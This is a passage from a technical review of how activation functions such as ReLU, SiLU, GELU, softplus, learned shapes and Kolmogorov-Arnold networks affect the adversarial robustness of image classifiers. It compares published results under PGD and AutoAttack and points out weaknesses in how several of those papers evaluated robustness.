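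In the experiments, accuracy barely changed within the predicted radius r. With 1,000 labelled images of 1s and 7s, r was 0.703, and accuracy stayed between 98.7% and 98.9% under all five attacks. That radius is about a third of the average perturbation that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an ordinary ReLU network on all ten digits.

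## Do smooth activations make adversarial training work better?

Smooth activations make adversarial training work better on ImageNet, where replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised robust accuracy by between 2.5 and 9 percentage points in three comparisons. On CIFAR-10 the gain is usually about one percentage point or less, and some researchers found none.

Most of the activations discussed so far gave the attacker worse gradients. Smooth adversarial training, a method from 2020, aims for better ones. It changes adversarial training only by replacing ReLU with a function whose slope changes gradually, such as softplus, SiLU or GELU. The better gradients are meant to help training, but they are also available to anyone who attacks the finished network.

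### Why ReLU's corner might matter

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a gradient computed before a neuron's pre-activation crosses zero is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Softplus's slope changes gradually, rising only from 0.49 to 0.51 as the pre-activation moves from −0.05 to 0.05.

Ordinary softplus is a loose copy of ReLU, since it outputs 0.69 at zero. A sharper version follows ReLU more closely:

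σ(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

With β = 10, the output at zero is 0.07, and the slope rises from 0.38 to 0.62 over the same move.

ReLU's corner could harm either half of adversarial training, since both the attack on the image and the update of the weights follow gradients.

The two-pixel network from the first section has the score F = σ(z₁) − 10σ(z₂). FGSM moves the image to (0.4, 0.35) and misses the dangerous corner at (0.6, 0.15), where F = −0.45. Training on the FGSM image can't fix this because the second neuron is off at that image, so its weights don't change.

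A smooth slope helps in two separate ways:

- **In the attack.** With softplus slopes, FGSM goes to (0.6, 0.15) instead. The second neuron is on at that point, so even ReLU's own gradient now changes its weights.
- **In the weight update.** Suppose the attack still produces the easy image (0.4, 0.35). The second neuron has z₂ = −0.65, where softplus has a slope of 0.34, so the gradient of F with respect to the neuron's two weights is about (−1.4, −1.2). A step of size 0.1 changes those weights from (1, −3) to (0.86, −3.12). With the other weights fixed, F at the dangerous corner rises from −0.45 to 0.55.

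### Smoothing only the backward pass

Replacing ReLU changes both the function that the network computes and the gradients used in training. The method's inventors separated these two effects with a surrogate gradient. They always used ReLU on the forward pass but used the slope of a sharpened softplus on the backward pass. They tested this for the attack alone, for the weight update alone, and for both.

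This is the technique attackers use in BPDA, applied here to training. In all three cases the finished network is an ordinary ReLU network, so any gain in robustness must come from better training, not from the shape of the activation at test time.

Training a ReLU network with softplus slopes raised robust accuracy on ImageNet in all three cases, and most when both steps used the smooth slope. But the gain was less than half of that from replacing ReLU outright. Better training gradients therefore explain part of the effect. The rest may come from the smooth function itself, or from the mismatch between softplus slopes and a network that still computes ReLU.

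### The ImageNet results, and a check with AutoAttack

The best-known result is for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with about 25 million weights. Smooth adversarial training raised its accuracy against a 200-step PGD attack at ε = 4/255 from 33.0% to 42.3%. Clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points, and training needed no more computation. A much larger network, EfficientNet-L1, reached 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% robust accuracy, well above earlier defences. That result combines the activation with a large increase in size, so it doesn't show how much the activation contributed.

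PGD alone is weak evidence for such claims. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) adds a test with AutoAttack at the same ε. The table gives ResNet-50's percentage accuracy after adversarial training with a one-step attack.

| Activation | Clean images | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.8 | 38.7 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| GELU | 67.4 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
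| Gain from GELU | 0.6 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 9.1 |

The gain grows as the attack gets stronger, whereas a gain from gradient masking would shrink. Masking also wouldn't stop Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients. Two of the researchers who ran this test had also worked on smooth adversarial training, so the test isn't independent.

A smooth activation improves the gradient for both the attacker and the trainer, whereas k-winners-take-all degraded it for both. Better gradients produce harder images for training and more useful weight updates. They also make the attack used in testing stronger, so a high score is more trustworthy.

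A convolutional network and a transformer of similar size were about equally robust when both used GELU. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-50, the convolutional network, scored 35.51%, and DeiT-S, the transformer, scored 35.50%. Researchers had reported that transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, were more robust than convolutional networks, but transformers normally use GELU and convolutional networks normally use ReLU.

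### How much depends on the training attack?

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) independently tested smooth activations on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 with a fast form of adversarial training and measured its accuracy under ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. Accuracy was 30.6% with ReLU, 33.1% with GELU and 34.1% with SiLU. Clean accuracy also rose, by 1.4 points with GELU and 2.1 with SiLU.

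PReLU, which has a corner at zero like ReLU but learns a slope for negative inputs, scored 30.4%, slightly below ReLU. This counts against the idea that smooth activations help merely by keeping neurons from switching off completely, since PReLU can do that too.

A gain of 2.5 to 3.5 points is much smaller than the 9 points reported earlier. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the training recipes differ in many ways and Peng and colleagues' ReLU network was about ten points less accurate on clean images than the one in the AutoAttack table.

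The strength of the training attack may matter more than the choice of activation. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the original finding as applying to weak training attacks, meaning PGD with few steps. If a smooth activation helps mainly by making a few-step attack stronger, using more steps with ReLU could give some of the same benefit. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of attack steps in training from 2 to 10 raised a ReLU network's robust accuracy from 47.8% to 50.8%.

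The ImageNet results are consistent with this. Peng and colleagues also trained a ReLU ResNet-50 with Mądry and colleagues' method, which normally uses several attack steps. It scored 35.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, almost the same as the GELU network trained against one step, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 63.9% against 67.4%. The networks come from different laboratories with different training recipes, so the match is only suggestive.

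There is also some evidence that smooth activations help even with a better training attack. Under the stronger training method, Peng and colleagues' full set of design changes, which includes SiLU, raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 44.1%, but they didn't report how much of that gain came from SiLU.

### On CIFAR-10, the gains are small and inconsistent

*Uncovering the Limits* also compares six activations on CIFAR-10. The models were wide residual networks, a type of convolutional network common in this field, and were trained with a ten-step attack. The table gives their robust accuracy, in per cent, against AutoAttack combined with another strong attack at ε = 8/255. Leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs.

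| Activation | Slope at zero | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | continuous | 51.4 | 59.5 |
| Leaky ReLU | jumps | 51.0 | 58.6 |
| ReLU | jumps | 50.8 | 58.4 |
| GELU | continuous | 50.7 | 59.4 |
| Softplus | continuous | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| ELU | continuous | 49.2 | 56.5 |

SiLU scores highest in both columns, beating ReLU by 0.6 and 1.1 points. But smoothness doesn't predict the rest of the ranking. ELU comes last in both columns even though its slope is continuous, and leaky ReLU beats the smooth softplus in both despite having a corner. GELU matches ReLU without the extra images and beats it by a point with them. Repeated runs of the ReLU network varied by about a quarter of a point, so several of these differences could be noise. The paper concludes that ReLU "remains a good choice".

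*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the best results with a different activation, softplus. On ResNet-18, a small network, softplus reached 54.3% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, compared with 53.6% for ReLU and 52.2% for GELU. On two wide residual networks, softplus led ReLU by only 0.5 and 0.4 points under AutoAttack. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, softplus was 0.1 points ahead of ReLU on one of the two networks and 0.2 points behind on the other.

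The paper suggests that small networks benefit more from smoothness, and that on CIFAR-10 an activation should never go below zero. The second suggestion fits GELU's poor result but not SiLU's first place in the other comparison, since SiLU also goes below zero.

Raising the weight decay, which keeps the weights small, from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased a ReLU network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%, about ten times the effect of switching to softplus. A comparison that uses the same weight decay for every activation may therefore mostly show which activation that value suits.

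*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared ReLU with SiLU, GELU and softplus, using the best of three weight-decay values for each activation. The comparison covered networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). After 100 passes through the data with TRADES, the smooth functions were no better than ReLU in most cases.

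The result changed when Huang and colleagues trained for 400 passes over the data with larger batches and averaged the weights during training. Under this regime, which they tried only on CIFAR-10, smooth functions, especially SiLU, did better than ReLU. They still chose ReLU for their recommended design.

They also found that smooth activations need an exemption from weight decay for the settings of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation brings each neuron's pre-activations to a standard size and then multiplies them by a learned factor γ. The reason for the exemption is probably that γ does something different to a smooth function:

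ReLU: σ(γz) = γ · σ(z)
SiLU: σ(γz) = γ · z · s(γz)

Reducing the input scale γ only shrinks ReLU's output, but it also changes SiLU's shape. As γ shrinks, the sigmoid factor s(γz) approaches ½ and SiLU becomes nearly linear. As γ grows, SiLU approaches the shape of ReLU. Weight decay on γ therefore gradually removes the nonlinearity, and a smooth activation's effective curvature depends partly on the training settings. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) links this curvature to overfitting.

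Together, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that SiLU gives a modest improvement when the rest of the training is already strong. They don't show that smooth activations help in general, although *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that smooth functions with an adjustable shape often outperform ReLU.

### A 2025 comparison that favoured ReLU

The most striking contrary result is from Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (December 2025). In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, they compared eleven activations in a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training on PGD examples and images with added Gaussian noise. They concluded that ReLU was best for keeping both clean and robust accuracy high.

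The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the eleven functions under three training schedules. CELU is a version of ELU that can adjust how quickly it flattens out for negative inputs. With a fixed learning rate (the step size for weight updates), ReLU scored 68.0% and SiLU 38.9%, a gap of about 29 points. No other comparison shows a gap close to that size.

| Activation | Fixed rate, 200 passes | Decaying rate, 200 passes | 14-step training attack, 100 passes |
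|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.0 | 50.7 | 54.9 |
| Softplus | 49.7 | 58.9 | 49.2 |
| CELU | 42.0 | 57.6 | 63.9 |
| SiLU | 38.9 | 45.5 | 40.8 |
| GELU | 38.3 | 37.5 | 46.7 |

The ranking depends heavily on the schedule. ReLU is first by a wide margin in the first column, but softplus and CELU beat it by 7 or 8 points in the second, and CELU beats it by 9 in the third. Changing only the learning rate shifts ReLU's score by 17 points. SiLU and GELU are behind ReLU in every column.

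A more serious problem is that Dang and colleagues compared the activations under FGSM only. They justified this by noting that FGSM already reduced the accuracy of a ReLU network without adversarial training to 3.4%, but that doesn't show that FGSM can find the weaknesses of an adversarially trained network. A smooth activation also gives FGSM a better gradient, so a one-step test may overstate ReLU's robustness relative to smooth activations.

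They also added Gaussian noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the attacker's limit of 0.031. The noise can disrupt a perturbation that the attacker computed without it. In a related experiment, a ReLU network's accuracy was 78.7% on clean images, 81% under a Carlini-Wagner attack and 83% under DeepFool. These results suggest that the attacks failed, since a working attack can't make a network more accurate. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary, so random noise added afterwards can easily push the image back. An attacker who knew about the noise would average gradients over it, as Athalye and colleagues did when they attacked stochastic activation pruning.

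The December 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence for ReLU, but they add to the evidence that an activation and a training schedule have to suit each other.

### What the leading models use

As of 2023, the most robust models usually used SiLU or GELU. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its best CIFAR-10 model in 2023 was Peng and colleagues' modified WRN-70-16, a wide residual network with 267 million weights that used SiLU. Their results show that little of its lead came from its design. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

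| Training images | WRN-70-16 | With all design changes | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 50.2 | 52.1 | 1.9 |
| Plus 1 million generated images | 65.0 | 66.3 | 1.3 |
| Plus 50 million generated images | 70.7 | 71.1 | 0.4 |

A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 generated the extra images. Increasing their number from 1 million to 50 million added 5.7 points to the unmodified network's score. All the design changes together, including those to depth, width and the first layers, added another 0.4 points. The first two rows differ in training method as well as data, so the images don't account for all of the 15-point increase between them. Network size also mattered. With 1 million generated images, an unmodified network with 37 million weights scored 61.7%, which is 3.4 points less than the larger WRN-70-16.

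The controlled comparisons in *Uncovering the Limits* also found that SiLU helped less than more data or a larger network. Adding 500,000 images to the ReLU baseline gained 7.6 points and using the largest network tested gained about 2.5, while SiLU gained 0.6 to 1.1.

On ImageNet, the activation accounts for a larger share of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues improved ResNet-50 one change at a time, its robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose by 9.1 points in total. The last change, switching to SiLU, contributed 3.2 of those points, about as much as rearranging the network's depth and width. Size made a larger difference. Among their ReLU networks, one with five times as many weights as ResNet-50 scored 7 points higher under AutoAttack.

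Many newer ImageNet models already use a smooth activation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) studied vision transformers and ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks that borrow design choices from transformers. Both normally use GELU. In their experiments, changes to the training scheme and the stem (the first layers that shrink the image) made the most difference. The most robust models against ℓ∞ attacks were ConvNeXts whose stem used overlapping convolutions instead of cutting the image into separate patches.

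## How curved should an activation be, and can its shape be learned?

An activation should probably bend more sharply than SiLU or GELU, but less sharply than ReLU. In the most direct evidence, the best curvature was between 4 and 10, compared with 0.5 for SiLU, but this comes from one research group that trained each network only once. A network can also learn the shape during training, which has worked well with millions of extra images and unreliably without them.

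### Measuring the bend

The curvature of an activation is the largest absolute value of its second derivative, max |σ''|. It measures how fast the slope changes at the point where it changes fastest. For softplus with a sharpness setting α,

σ(z) = (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αz))
σ'(z) = s(αz)
σ''(z) = α · s(αz) · (1 − s(αz))

The product s(1 − s) peaks at ¼ when s = ½, which happens at z = 0, so the curvature is α/4. For SiLU with the same setting,

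σ(z) = z · s(αz)
σ''(z) = α · s(αz) · (1 − s(αz)) · [2 + αz(1 − 2s(αz))]

The second term in the square brackets is zero at z = 0 and negative everywhere else, so the peak is again at zero. The formula gives α · ¼ · 2 = α/2 there.

With α = 1, softplus has a curvature of 0.25 and SiLU 0.5. GELU's is about 0.8. ReLU's curvature is infinite because its slope jumps at zero, and softplus and SiLU both approach ReLU as α grows. Their slopes always go from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, so a larger α squeezes the same change into a narrower band around zero.

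### Low curvature reduces overfitting

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting if it continues for too long. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on held-out images.

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* compares five activations in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent under a 20-step PGD attack with five restarts. LiSHT is z · tanh(z), and Mish is a smooth function similar to SiLU.

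| Activation | Curvature | Training images | Test images | Gap | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3 | 47.2 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.5 | 49.3 | 33.2 | 51.1 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5 | 49.3 | 16.1 | 50.2 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 7.8 | 49.6 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 7.2 | 49.4 |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrinks from 33 points with ReLU to 7 with SiLU, almost entirely because training accuracy falls. Test accuracy hardly changes, and with early stopping ReLU scores highest. The practical benefit of low curvature is that the network no longer depends on early stopping. This matters more on CIFAR-100, where overfitting is worse. After full training there, SiLU scored 24.3% and ReLU 18.8%, while with early stopping SiLU scored 25.8% and ReLU 25.9%.

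Maximum curvature doesn't fully explain the gaps, since LiSHT overfits more than ReLU, whose corner has infinite curvature. LiSHT's slope runs from −1 to 1, so it changes twice as much as ReLU's. The paper's experiments with leaky ReLU also suggest that the total change in slope matters. The gap was 4 points with a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs and 38 points with a slope of −0.2, although both functions have a corner. Overfitting seems to depend on how far the function departs from a straight line over the values that neurons receive.

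The paper also suggests how high curvature could hurt robustness directly. For a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the second derivatives of the score with respect to the image are

∇²f(x) = W₁ᵀ · diag(σ''(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) · W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A larger σ'' lets the score bend more as the image changes. Suppose an attacker has to raise the score by 1 and its slope in the best direction is 1. If the score follows a straight line, the attacker needs a perturbation of size 1. If its second derivative is 4, the attacker needs only 0.5, because 0.5 + ½ · 4 · 0.5² = 1. The argument holds the slope fixed, which training does not do, and the paper offers it as intuition rather than proof.

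### The best test accuracy comes at moderate curvature

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the curvature that gives the highest robust accuracy on test images. They used a family of activations called RCT-AF, in which each new function is z · g(z), where g is the slope of the previous function. Starting from scaled softplus, the first step produces scaled SiLU, and the second produces a function with more bends. Each step doubles the second derivative at zero, because the second derivative of z · g(z) there is 2g'(0). The three functions therefore have curvatures at zero of α/4, α/2 and α.

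Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each whole-number α from 1 to 50 and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. At the same α, the three functions gave quite different results. When they plotted accuracy against curvature instead of α, the three curves nearly coincided up to a curvature of about 15. Accuracy rose until a curvature of about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined. They found the same pattern with a wide residual network, on CIFAR-100, and with two other forms of adversarial training.

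| Activation | Curvature | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1 | 78.4 | 43.11 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.5 | 48.08 |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.6 | 48.75 |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2 | 51.37 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9 | 51.69 |
| Scaled softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.7 | 54.57 |
| Scaled SiLU, α = 14 | 7 | 87.2 | 54.79 |
| Third function, α = 7 | 7 | 86.1 | 54.49 |

Raising α from 1 to 14 increased SiLU's robust accuracy by 6.7 points, putting it 3.1 points above GELU, the best of the standard functions. Among SiLU, Mish and GELU, robust accuracy rises with curvature. (Yu and colleagues list Mish's curvature as 0.362, but direct calculation gives about 0.64.) ELU is an exception, with higher curvature than all three but the lowest robust accuracy in the table.

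Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Choosing the best curvature after seeing the results also favours the new functions. But the three functions scored within 0.3 points of one another at a curvature of 7, which serves as a partial repeat. A 3-point gain is also far larger than the quarter-point variation that *Uncovering the Limits* found between repeated runs of a ReLU network.

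Members of the same group had found a similar optimum a year earlier. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, proposed the function

σ(z) = (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(−αz)) + z

after first clipping z to the range from −γ/α to γ/α. Apart from the clipping, this is just scaled softplus written differently, since ln(1 + e^(−αz)) + αz = ln(e^(αz) + 1). Its best result on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was 51.96% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% for ReLU. That came at α = 36, a curvature of 9.

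AutoAttack makes this a reasonably strong test, but the comparison is uneven. The paper compares RCR-AF's best result across the α values tested, with one run at each, against ReLU's best of three runs. The clipping limit also tightened as α rose (to about ±1.85 at α = 36), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. The paper justifies the function with an upper bound on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of networks could fit random labels. For a fixed γ, the bound keeps falling as α grows, so it doesn't explain why accuracy peaks.

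### From curvature to a sharper loss

Yu and colleagues explain the decline at high curvature by the sharpness of the loss, meaning how strongly the loss curves when the weights change. Earlier work had associated flatter minima with better results on new images. For the squared loss L = ½(f − y)², take a weight w that multiplies an input x on its way into a hidden neuron, and let v be the weight on that neuron's output. Then

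∂²L/∂w² = (v · σ'(z) · x)² + (f − y) · v · σ''(z) · x²

The second term grows with σ'' and with the error f − y, which is often large during adversarial training. When v = x = 1 and the slope and error are both 0.5, the two terms add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for a σ'' of 0.5, and to 0.25 + 3.5 = 3.75 for a σ'' of 7. With σ'' still at 7 and an error of −0.5, the sum is −3.25. In a deeper network, similar terms add up along every path from the weight to the output.

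Yu and colleagues took the root mean square of these second derivatives over all the weights, so that positive and negative values wouldn't cancel. The result was lowest at curvatures between 4 and 10 and higher on both sides, which matches the accuracy curve. However, they measured it on networks trained without adversarial examples, so they haven't shown that sharpness causes the loss of robustness.

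The formula also gives no obvious reason for the loss to become sharper below a curvature of 4. For that side, Yu and colleagues argue that a gently curved activation is too close to a straight line, which limits what the network can learn. Clean accuracy did fall there. But scaled SiLU is only ordinary SiLU with its input and output rescaled:

z · s(αz) = (1/α) · SiLU(αz)

A network with ordinary SiLU can reproduce α = 14 by scaling its weights to make the pre-activations 14 times larger and divide the outputs by 14, so in principle α doesn't change what the network can represent. It probably matters because it affects which weights training finds, so the best range may shift with weight decay and normalisation, which also affect SiLU's effective curvature.

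### A wide gap can go with high test accuracy

One paper favours low curvature and the other moderate curvature, but the first mainly measures the gap between training and test accuracy, while the second measures test accuracy alone. An experiment in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* shows both effects. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for scaled SiLU on CIFAR-10 at the end of training.

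| α | Curvature | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7 | 49.6 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2 | 50.6 | 38.6 |

The network with a curvature of 5 has the widest gap and the best test accuracy. It is also the only one inside the range that Yu and colleagues recommend. With early stopping, it beat ReLU by 0.33 points on attacked images and 1.24 on clean ones. The two papers' results therefore show test accuracy changing in the same direction, at least up to a curvature of 5.

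The two studies report gains of different sizes. Raising SiLU's curvature from 0.5 to 5 gained 1.7 points in the earlier study, while raising it to 7 gained 6.7 points in the later one. The studies also used different attacks and training methods. Yu and colleagues' main training method, DAJAT, uses data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. A sharper bend may help the network fit its training data more closely, which would be useful when something else limits overfitting.

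### Letting training choose the shape

Extra training images also limit overfitting, and *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* tests learned shapes with and without them. The paper's main proposal is PSSiLU (parametric shifted SiLU):

σ(z) = z · (s(αz) − β) / (1 − β)

Training adjusts α and β along with the weights, and the whole network shares the same two values. The curvature is α / (2(1 − β)). A positive β makes the output positive for strongly negative inputs. This form was chosen after tests of ordinarily trained networks against weak attacks, in which sharper bends and positive outputs for negative inputs both seemed to help.

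They then trained WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, against ten-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031, after training on CIFAR-10 alone and with 6 million generated images added. PSoftplus and PSiLU are scaled softplus and scaled SiLU with a learned α.

| Activation | Curvature | CIFAR-10 only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.25 | 44.41 | 49.14 |
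| ELU | 1 | 45.85 | 50.79 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 47.51 | 55.10 |
| ReLU | infinite | 45.98 | 59.27 |
| PSiLU | learned | 47.03 | 60.37 |
| PSoftplus | learned | 46.68 | 60.94 |
| PSSiLU | learned | 48.26 | 61.96 |

PSSiLU's 61.96% was the best result on RobustBench for this type of network at the time. On the smaller ResNet-18, PSSiLU raised accuracy with generated images from 53.67% to 58.21%, a gain of about 4.5 points. Keeping ReLU and replacing ResNet-18 with WRN-28-10 gained 5.6 points, only about one point more, and added 25 million weights.

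Curvature could explain the order of softplus, SiLU, ReLU and PSSiLU in the last column. Softplus and SiLU would be too gently curved, ReLU too sharply, and PSSiLU in between. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't give the learned α of each network. It does show that training pushed PSiLU and PSoftplus towards ReLU's shape, so their curvature must have risen well above the starting values of 0.5 and 0.25.

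Other results fit this pattern less well. ELU has twice SiLU's curvature but scores 4 points lower with the generated images. Without them, SiLU beats ReLU. *Uncovering the Limits* found SiLU about a point ahead of ReLU even with 500,000 extra images, so the ranking also depends on the training recipe.

PSSiLU's lead over PSiLU is hard to attribute to its shape. A penalty on β drove β to zero during training, which turns PSSiLU into PSiLU, yet PSSiLU scored 1.6 points higher. The paper suggests that the additional parameter helps training reach a better solution. But each network was trained with only one random seed, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

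Learning the shape also helps less consistently without the generated images. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 alone, PSiLU scored 1.3 points lower than fixed SiLU, and PSSiLU was level with ReLU. With 500,000 additional real images instead of the generated ones, PSSiLU reached 53.8% on WRN-28-10, below ReLU's 55.5%.

### SPLASH: a flexible shape with weak tests

Tavakoli, Agostinelli and Baldi (2020), in *SPLASH*, gave training much more freedom. Their activation consists of straight segments that meet at fixed hinges:

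σ(z) = Σ over b of [ a_b · max(0, z − b) + c_b · max(0, −z − b) ]

Setting b to 0, 1, 2 and 2.5 gives seven hinges, placed symmetrically around zero. Each layer learns eight numbers, a_b and c_b for each b, which set the slopes of the segments. The function starts out as ReLU. In a ResNet-20, it resembled leaky ReLU early in training and a roughly symmetric curve later. When Tavakoli and colleagues trained a new network with the final shape fixed from the start, it performed no better than one with ReLU, so on clean images the benefit came from letting the shape change during training.

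The SPLASH paper reports that SPLASH activations make networks up to 31% more robust without adversarial training. The table shows how many of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each attack caused ResNet-20 to misclassify.

| Attack | ReLU | SPLASH |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel | 689 | 493 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 736 | 617 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 903 | 870 |

The advantage nearly disappears under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the strongest of the three. That attack was probably poorly tuned, since it failed on 97 images against the ReLU network despite having no limit on perturbation size. Tavakoli and colleagues used neither PGD nor AutoAttack. Their results are good evidence that SPLASH improves clean accuracy a little, but they provide almost no evidence about its robustness to a competent attacker.

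### A learned function on every connection

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, take learned activations furthest. An ordinary layer learns one weight per connection and applies the same activation at every neuron. A KAN layer learns a separate function φ for each connection and adds up the results:

y_j = Σ over i of φ_ij(x_i)

Each activation φ in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network is usually a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. The network is named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable.

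Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared KANs with ordinary networks with similar numbers of weights. They suggested that splitting a function into many simple curves might keep each curve from becoming steep, which would lower the network's Lipschitz constant. But the architecture does not limit how steep a spline can become during training.

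The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for their largest networks without adversarial training, at ε = 32/255 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. NES is a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from random changes to the image, much like SPSA.

| Data | Network | FGSM | PGD | Square | NES | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected KAN | 37.8 | 1.6 | 24.2 | 0 | 0 |
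| MNIST | Fully connected ordinary | 9.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | Convolutional KAN | 84.7 | 31.3 | 56.8 | 58.9 | 18.89 |
| MNIST | Convolutional ordinary | 55.9 | 0.01 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional KAN | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional ordinary | 1.9 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0 |

The fully connected KAN looks far more robust than its ordinary counterpart under FGSM and Square Attack, but AutoAttack fools it on every image, as it does all the other fully connected KANs, whatever their size or dataset. The convolutional KAN's 18.89% on MNIST is more convincing because PGD reduced accuracy more than the black-box attacks did, as an iterative white-box attack should, but the advantage disappears on CIFAR-10.

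Alter and colleagues also trained both kinds of network adversarially. On CIFAR-10, the large convolutional KAN scored 35.6% under 30 steps of PGD and the ordinary network scored 25.0%, with nearly equal clean accuracy. KANs also did better under every other attack the team tried, but the team did not use AutoAttack. The ordinary network is also a weak baseline. It was trained for only 20 epochs, and its 25.0% is about half of what ReLU networks reached under PGD in the overfitting experiments.

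*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, August 2026) tests three newer KAN designs for images, averaging five runs of each. Without a defence, all three kept less than 8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training raised this to between 38% and 54.6%. Going from 10 to 50 attack steps lowered the best network's accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which suggests that more PGD steps would have little further effect. These accuracies are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could only lower them, although Meymani and Razavi-Far call such figures lower-bound estimates. They didn't run AutoAttack.

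The Carlini-Wagner results look unreliable. On SVHN, an undefended KAN kept 72% accuracy under this attack, even though PGD, which strictly limits the size of the perturbation, cut the same network's accuracy to 25%.

The benchmark includes no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether KANs are more robust. Meymani and Razavi-Far summarise earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. For example, KANs did better on time series, but one MNIST study found ordinary networks better under both FGSM and PGD. PoolKANNeXt, the most robust design under PGD on CIFAR-10, also contains convolutions and standard GELU and SiLU activations, so the learned functions may contribute little to its 54.6%.

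## Can changing the activations of an already trained network make it more robust?

Changing the activations of an already trained network probably does not make it much more robust. The best-tested method, MeanSparse, raised the robust accuracy of some leading models by one to three percentage points under AutoAttack, but an attack with surrogate gradients eliminated the entire gain on three CIFAR models.

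Changing the activations after training is attractive because it takes almost no compute, whereas adversarial training takes a lot, and every new activation discussed in the last two sections needs a new training run. But because the weights stay fixed, the network can't learn to use the new activation, so any gain has to come from the altered function itself.

### JumpReLU

Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, proposed an early version of this idea. Their activation silences weak positive signals as well as negative ones:

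σ(z) = z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise

With κ = 0 this is ReLU. A larger κ switches off more neurons, which lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The user can try several values on held-out images without retraining. Erichson and colleagues used the same κ in every layer. They chose 1.0 for a small MNIST network, where this barely affected clean accuracy, but only 0.07 for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

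They hoped the threshold would remove small perturbations, and it does for a neuron that stays below κ. But with κ = 0.07, when a neuron's input rises from 0.06 to 0.08, its output rises from 0 to 0.08, four times the change in its input. Quantised activations involve the same tradeoff, since many small errors become a few larger ones.

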